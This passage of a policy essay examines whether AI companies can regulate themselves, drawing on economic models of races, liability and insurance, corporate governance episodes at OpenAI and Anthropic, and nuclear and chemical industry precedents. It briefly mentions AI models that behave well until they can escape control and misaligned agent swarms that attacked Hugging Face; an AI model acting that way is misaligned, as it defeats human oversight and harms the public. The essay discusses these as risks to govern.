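The mechanism is plausible. Few people can train frontier models, and those in California can leave for a rival immediately because the state doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. They can also judge a technical practice better than most customers. But Amodei doesn't name the practice or count the cases, and he is describing his own company's good influence. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. A rival can cheaply match a published safety framework or a new research team. Holding back a finished model for six months might impress the same candidates, but it would cost far more than a few hires are worth.

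Staff often own shares, so they benefit financially when the company grows. By threatening to leave, they can protect a safety practice, but they can also defeat a board that puts the company's value at risk.

### Fear of regulation

Gavoor's motive for self-regulation, heading off the state, has a formal theory behind it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled an industry that pollutes and a public that wants it to pollute less. Events happen in three stages:

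1. The companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on their choice.
2. The public sees the cut and decides whether to campaign for a stricter rule. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government's rule depends on how hard each side pushes.
3. The companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result.

The companies know roughly what would provoke a campaign, so they may offer just enough to prevent one. In simplified notation, the public stays at home if

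U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f

where V is the voluntary cut, M is the further cut that the government would require after a campaign, U is the value of the total cut to the public, m is what the public would spend on lobbying, and f is the cost of getting organised in the first place.

The public can gain from this because political action is expensive. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that the campaign would cost 30, which leaves 70. The companies instead make voluntary cuts worth 75. If the public campaigned anyway, it would start from a better position and might end up with cuts worth 103 at a cost of 28, which also leaves 75. It therefore has nothing to gain from a campaign, and it is 5 better off than if the companies had done nothing and it had fought for the law. The companies gain as well, since they avoid both the stricter rule and the cost of lobbying against it.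 (The result requires that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's works.)

The companies restrain themselves only because the threat of law is credible. If organising a campaign costs too much, the public can't threaten them with a law, and they cut nothing. If organising becomes very cheap, they may also cut nothing, because preventing a law would require nearly as much sacrifice as the law itself, and they may prefer to fight it. Companies can forestall a law in more cases when they act together, since each would like the others to make the sacrifice. The paper's data on toxic releases from American factories are consistent with the theory.

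AI doesn't fit all the assumptions behind the case for self-regulation. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary restraint is binding, for example because a company has built cleaner equipment into its factory, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework once the threat of regulation has passed. Lyon argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public because activists can still press for a law if it proves inadequate. People who believe humanity could soon lose its chance to control AI deny that activists will still be able to do this.

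People may also be too easily satisfied by voluntary measures. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tougher regulation, especially when every company in the industry joined. An accord signed by most of the best-known AI companies comes close to that level of participation.

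The threat of federal law was weak when the companies signed the accord to police themselves. The same day, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies still have reason to worry about the incoming Congress, the states and the European Union, but they can also spend money to remove a threat of regulation. At a meeting in November 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned Trump that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose the AI race. Trump said the administration should respond with an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*.

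Lyon's article in Regulation distinguishes self-regulation that an industry begins under threat from voluntary programmes that the government sponsors. Government-sponsored programmes tend to appear when political resistance has ruled out anything stronger. They can also make matters worse, because an industry that expects a mild programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill. The White House accord looks more like a government-sponsored programme than like the bargain in the model.

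A single company may even restrain itself to bring about a law. In 1988, after new evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out worldwide by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes and gained the most from the change. Lyon argues that such an example can persuade regulators better than lobbying, because it shows that a rule is affordable. Anthropic's early use of embedded evaluators could have the same effect. The CFC rules were worth having even though they benefited DuPont, and the same could be true of Amodei's proposals if, as Karpf argues, they would benefit Anthropic.

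### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Trump's remark applies most directly to liability. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out this limit formally. Someone is "judgment-proof" if they can't pay everything they legally owe. A person with $30,000 has no more to lose from an accident that does $100,000 of damage than from one that does $30,000.

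Suppose an AI company worth $2 trillion wants to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

Society's expected loss = 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

The company's expected loss = 1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion at most

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its financial reason to avoid the disaster is at most 2% as strong as society's. If it expected to earn $50 billion from the model, the release would look profitable even after it subtracted its own expected loss of $20 billion, although the expected harm to society is 20 times the earnings.

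The company will also spend too little on making the model safe. In Shavell's model, the best amount of care for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the harm. A company that is indifferent to risk and whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. Take a safeguard that would halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $500 billion of expected harm but save the company only $10 billion, so the company wouldn't pay $15 billion for it.

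That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. A negligence rule, under which it pays only if it failed to take due care, gives it a stronger incentive. If courts counted the safeguard as part of due care, installing it would remove the company's entire expected liability of $20 billion, so the safeguard would be worth buying at $15 billion. But courts would need to know what due care means for a new kind of model, and the company would still refuse to buy a safeguard that cost $30 billion.

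Trump's claim holds for harms that a company could pay for. If a model enables a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion can compensate everyone. Sacks's faith in product liability is reasonable in such cases, as long as victims can prove who was responsible. But once the harm exceeds the company's value, the amount the company stands to lose stops growing.

Even a company's full value may overstate what its investors expect to lose. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, observes that shareholders often earn back more than they invested in companies that never fully compensate society for the damage they do, citing tobacco, asbestos and opioids. Large companies also put risky business into subsidiaries with few assets. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, would begin with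 strict liability for AI and let claims pass up the chain of ownership until they reach an owner who can pay. That would keep companies from using subsidiaries to avoid claims, but no owner has $100 trillion. Liability also requires a working court, and there might not be one after a permanent loss of control.

Trump also told reporters that "we automatically have regulation" from the Justice Department and the FBI, AP reported. Shavell includes criminal penalties among his remedies because prison might deter an executive when the loss of the company's assets would not. But careless testing of an AI model usually isn't a crime. His remedies also include direct safety regulation, which requires precautions before anyone gets hurt. It can therefore work whatever the company can pay, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require.

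### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks and refuse to cover it if it is reckless. But companies won't buy enough insurance by choice. In the example, 98% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the company would never have to pay for itself. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell finds that this makes companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. Otherwise, it can make them less careful, because the insurer would pay for the harm instead.

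No insurer could cover $100 trillion. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Trout thinks the market won't fix this without a law. He would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. Each member would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give the companies a financial reason to be "policing each other", as Trump said they would. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller disasters to also make extinction less likely. That seems right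 for weak security, which can cause accidents of every size. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it can escape control, because there may be no smaller accidents for an insurer to learn from.

### Executives' own survival

Executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and they fear death regardless of how much money their company has. This is a good answer to the judgment-proof problem, because that fear gives them a reason to prevent the very disasters that liability fails to deter.

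But they have much more to gain than most people. Amodei writes that he began as a biologist looking for better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family, and came to see AI as the most effective way to speed up that work. Someone with that hope, or with a fortune in company shares, might accept a 1% chance of death for a good chance of success, much as a patient might choose risky surgery. Unlike the patient, an executive who makes this choice about a dangerous model is deciding for eight billion people, most of whom have not agreed to the risk and own no shares in the company.

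Executives will also fear the danger only if they believe in it. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build tend not to run companies that build it. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups. If five companies with similar models estimate the risk differently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate may well be the wrong one. An executive who expects a rival to go ahead has less reason to stop, since stopping would hardly improve anyone's chances of survival.

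Executives also want to keep their jobs. Strine describes large institutional investors pressing managers to deliver returns immediately or face replacement. A chief executive is more likely to lose the job over a year of poor results than over a small risk of disaster.

### Company structures meant to resist profit

Some AI companies have tried to limit investors' power through their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board stayed in control, with a duty to the mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

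It did so on November 17, 2023, when it removed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had agreed to leave the board. Trout cites the employees' threat as an example of how easily an AI company can lose the people who make up much of its value.

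Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety procedures, and they called on governments to regulate.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the claims about Altman and said they had found him forthcoming. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

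If the review is right, the decision that investors and staff overruled was not about safety, and the episode is weaker evidence that the profit motive overrides caution. The staff might also have supported a board that explained itself better. But the old board had full legal authority to choose the chief executive and could not enforce its choice. It would probably have faced similar pressure if it had dismissed him over a dangerous model, unless it could have convinced the staff of the danger. Toner and McCauley's word "reliably" is therefore fair, although a single case can't establish that such boards always fail.

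OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The restructuring removed the caps on those returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. So one of the strongest protections in OpenAI's structure came from public officials with legal powers. The Foundation's shares also give it a financial interest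 in the company's growth, even if it spends the proceeds on charity.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded in 2021. That status protects directors who sacrifice profit for the mission, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC later reported.

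Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and have the right to elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those decisions are evidence that its present leaders will sometimes put safety before profit, but they don't show whether the trust could restrain leaders who wouldn't. If directors elected by the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff did.

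## How competition weakens voluntary restraint

Company leaders who want to put safety first may still cut precautions because they expect a less careful rival to overtake them. Thomas writes that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He adds that OpenAI shortened its pre-release safety tests in response to this pressure. The companies might all prefer a slower race, but no single company can slow it.

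### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

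A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each team's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety. If both take complete precautions, each has a payoff of 0.5 and there is no risk of disaster. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. The rival has the same reason to cut. Once both are at 0.9, their chances are equal again and each has a payoff of only 0.45, but either could raise its own to 0.476 by cutting its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 0.9.

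The cuts end when both teams are at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. A team that went down to 0.4, for example, would lower its payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team has halved its own chance of success without getting ahead of the other.

### What makes the race more dangerous

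When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general formula for n teams is

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise the teams take complete precautions. The risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls when capability varies more, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. If µ were 2 instead of 1, the two hostile teams in the example would take complete precautions.

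Knowledge also affects the risk. With µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance about capabilities is safest because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 90%.

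The rows with full enmity are probably too pessimistic for AI companies, because an executive who fears dying in a catastrophe should much prefer a rival's success. But the table shows that lower enmity doesn't remove the danger once teams know their capabilities, and frontier companies learn a good deal about each other from published test results and from the staff they hire away. Their leads are also small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

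Companies still have reasons not to hide their results. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs, and it would also leave the public unable to check what companies do. Their model is simplified in other ways. It assumes a single race with a single winner, and that every precaution slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes a product more useful. More teams don't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough not to take risks with safety.

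### When rules help and when they harm

A race doesn't always justify regulation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who compete over many rounds and copy whichever strategies do well. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one (s here is speed) and saves the cost of precautions, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When a large prize is close, two thresholds matter:

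- The developers as a group do better if all of them are careful when p > 1 − 1/s.
- They tend to become careful without any rules when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the first threshold is 33%. Careless developers as a group then collect 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much as careful ones would in the same time, so they do worse than careful ones once p is above a third. The second threshold is much higher, at 78%, because a developer gains so much over a rival by being careless. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it with a careless one, while a careful developer gets half the prize at best.

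Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all be better off not racing, and rules can help. Above 78%, they take precautions without being required to. Below 33%, compulsory precautions do harm because they delay the benefits. If the prize will take a long time to reach, careful developers often do better without rules, and it can make sense to encourage more risk-taking.

These results are a useful warning against regulating every race in the same way, but 33% is far too high a threshold for a catastrophe that harms the public. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, and even when they let setbacks spread, only developers are harmed. Suppose a disaster did ten times as much harm to the world as the prize was worth. Carelessness would then be worth 1.5 × (1 − p − 10p), and society would lose from it once p was above about 3%. Developers who didn't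 have to pay for that harm would still race at any risk up to 78%.

Both models assume that people calculate their responses to rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of real participants in a similar position. They chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk of as much as 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended partly on what their opponent did, their fear of falling behind and their appetite for risk. A laboratory game can't reproduce the pressures on a chief executive, but the finding suggests that reassuring a cautious company about its rivals could make it more cautious.

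*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing adds to the risks a racer itself faces and makes its opponents more likely to race. It therefore disputes the usual assumption that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a company would slow down once it trusted the others to do so. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

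### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development without waiting for anyone else to do so. It published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a model became too capable for the company's existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause work on it.

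Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps, release risk reports every three to six months, and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets out how outsiders will review the risk reports. The public could learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but none of them requires the company to stop.

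Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Their argument is reasonable, since a pause by Anthropic alone might only give the lead to a less careful company. But in Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to change course when he hears the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition made it harder to keep.

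The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law. The race to the top spread a safety practice but didn't protect the promise that could have harmed Anthropic the most. He objects that the new version largely replaces firm limits with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. According to Anthropic's list of versions, the company revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

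Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the loss of business, so Thomas is too generous in writing that competition left the company "no choice". But its decision is strong evidence that voluntary restraint can fail even at a company that advertises its caution.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI planned for the same pressure. When it updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

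To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide whether to accept the safety staff's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

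The clause apparently remains in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company was still using the framework to judge whether its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

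The public notice is better than a silent change, and the condition about overall risk makes some sense. If a rival's model already helps amateurs make a pathogen, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. But several companies could reason this way one after another, each deciding that it adds little to the existing danger. It also doesn't help much if each stays slightly more careful than the worst company, because the worst company then sets the standard for all of them.

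### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned on September 8, 2026, with a public warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic that year for its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, and still thought its efforts were sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

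Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his thread.

That belief can make even a company with no enmity cut its precautions. Suppose that in the two-team race, Company A doesn't care who succeeds (e = 0) but expects Company B to choose a safety level of only 0.2. If A takes complete precautions, it wins 2% of the time and the chance of disaster is about 78%. If A cuts its safety level to 0.53, it wins 22% of the time and the chance of disaster falls to about 73%. Given what A believes, the cut is the responsible choice. But B may believe the same about A. If both are wrong and both cut to 0.53, the chance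 of disaster is 47%, whereas it would have been zero if they had trusted each other and taken complete precautions.

Coxon's account of his colleagues' motives is one man's testimony, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about how seriously they take the danger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence because he is responsible for that work.

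### Amodei's call to slow down together

Rival companies had begun to admit the problem publicly before Coxon left. In July, Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world might need the option to buy time and warned that any company trying to slow down alone would face competitive pressure, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

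Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. By pacing, he meant that companies would keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work and outside checks could keep up. He had seen little use for a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

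Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if others did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, beginning with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to agree on. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

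Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he also told Fortune OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Musk posted only "Dario is right", without making any commitment. He had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

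Karpf pointed out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was still preparing to go public. He concluded that Amodei's concern came second to his commercial ambitions, and that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they hindered the company. The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy makes that prediction hard to dismiss. It is also a reason to put the second step of Amodei's plan into law, where Anthropic could not revise it.

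President Trump said that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that some guardrails were possible but gave no details, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported. Suspicion of an industry that asks for rules is healthy, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real. And in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams gamble because they believe a rival's victory would be a disaster. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, also feared losing to China and wanted companies to take the lead on safety, although their leaders had just said that they could not do all of it alone.

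Chinese commentators doubted the companies' sincerity for a different reason. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei had also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China, which lent the charge some support. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, said of AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." In the race models, companies behave this way when nothing binds them. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was too strong, because OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express. The two-week pause was still far shorter than the year or two Amodei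 hoped for.

### The antitrust obstacle

If no company wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like one of these, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

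Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal government.

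The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly companies agree to it. A company that pauses by its own decision faces little risk, so Sacks was right that nobody needs permission to do that. The risk is greater if each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause, and greatest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties would let companies trust each other to pause, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

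Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman's view that companies needn't wait for one is right for steps each can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. Companies can't request such a waiver in Europe. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only similar protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

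Other critics think the companies want the waiver for its own sake. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, while The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that pacing would create a cartel. The worry is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. If three companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would keep paying for the old models, and the companies would put off billions of dollars in training costs. An outsider could not easily tell whether they had delayed for safety or for profit. Felstead wants a way for companies to coordinate, but also opposes a general exemption and would attach conditions to a narrow one.

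A waiver would only permit an agreement, and a company that refused to join could keep racing and tempt the others to leave. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given level of capability would solve both problems, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring, and none could opt out. Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace AI was to regulate all the American frontier companies, including the unwilling ones.

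## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Competitors in other industries promised to police each other before AI companies did. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers, Boeing and molecular biologists have all helped to write or enforce their own safety rules. Some did it much better than others, and the differences help to predict how well AI companies will regulate themselves.

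### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear operator joined. Rees (1994) recounts INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* and considers the institute a surprising success. He calls the utilities hostages of each other because, after the accident, another meltdown at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

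INPO sets standards that go beyond the law and inspects each plant about every two years. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. INPO has about 375 staff, including engineers on loan from the utilities for up to two years. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its inspectors watch operators respond to simulated emergencies and give the plant a score from 1 to 5. If an accident or a worrying trend affects the industry, INPO can issue recommendations that every member must follow.

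INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). It has relied instead on embarrassment, money and the regulator. At an annual meeting, INPO's president would gather the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tell them every plant's score. Anyone responsible for a badly run plant had to explain its problems to the others. The industry's mutual insurer also sees INPO's evaluations, and has charged well-run plants less. If these pressures fail, the regulator, the NRC, can shut a plant down.

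This system took years to become effective. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The decisive test came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including staff who slept on the job. The company did too little about them, and it took a government order, issued by the NRC in 1987, to close the plant. INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, which helped to remove several top executives.

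American plants became safer. By 2010, automatic emergency shutdowns were much rarer and workers' collective exposure to radiation was about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and there were no utilities outside INPO to compare with its members. Both INPO and the NRC also failed to notice that acid was eating through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left there to hold back the coolant.

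INPO's success has come with some secrecy toward the public. INPO told GAO that utilities would be less candid if it published its evaluations, which is probably true. But GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, later opposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with industry self-assessments.

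### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole industry. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

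The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much and how. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

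King and Lenox could check the companies' progress because federal law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they did not simply add up the pounds. For each facility they calculated

toxicity-weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

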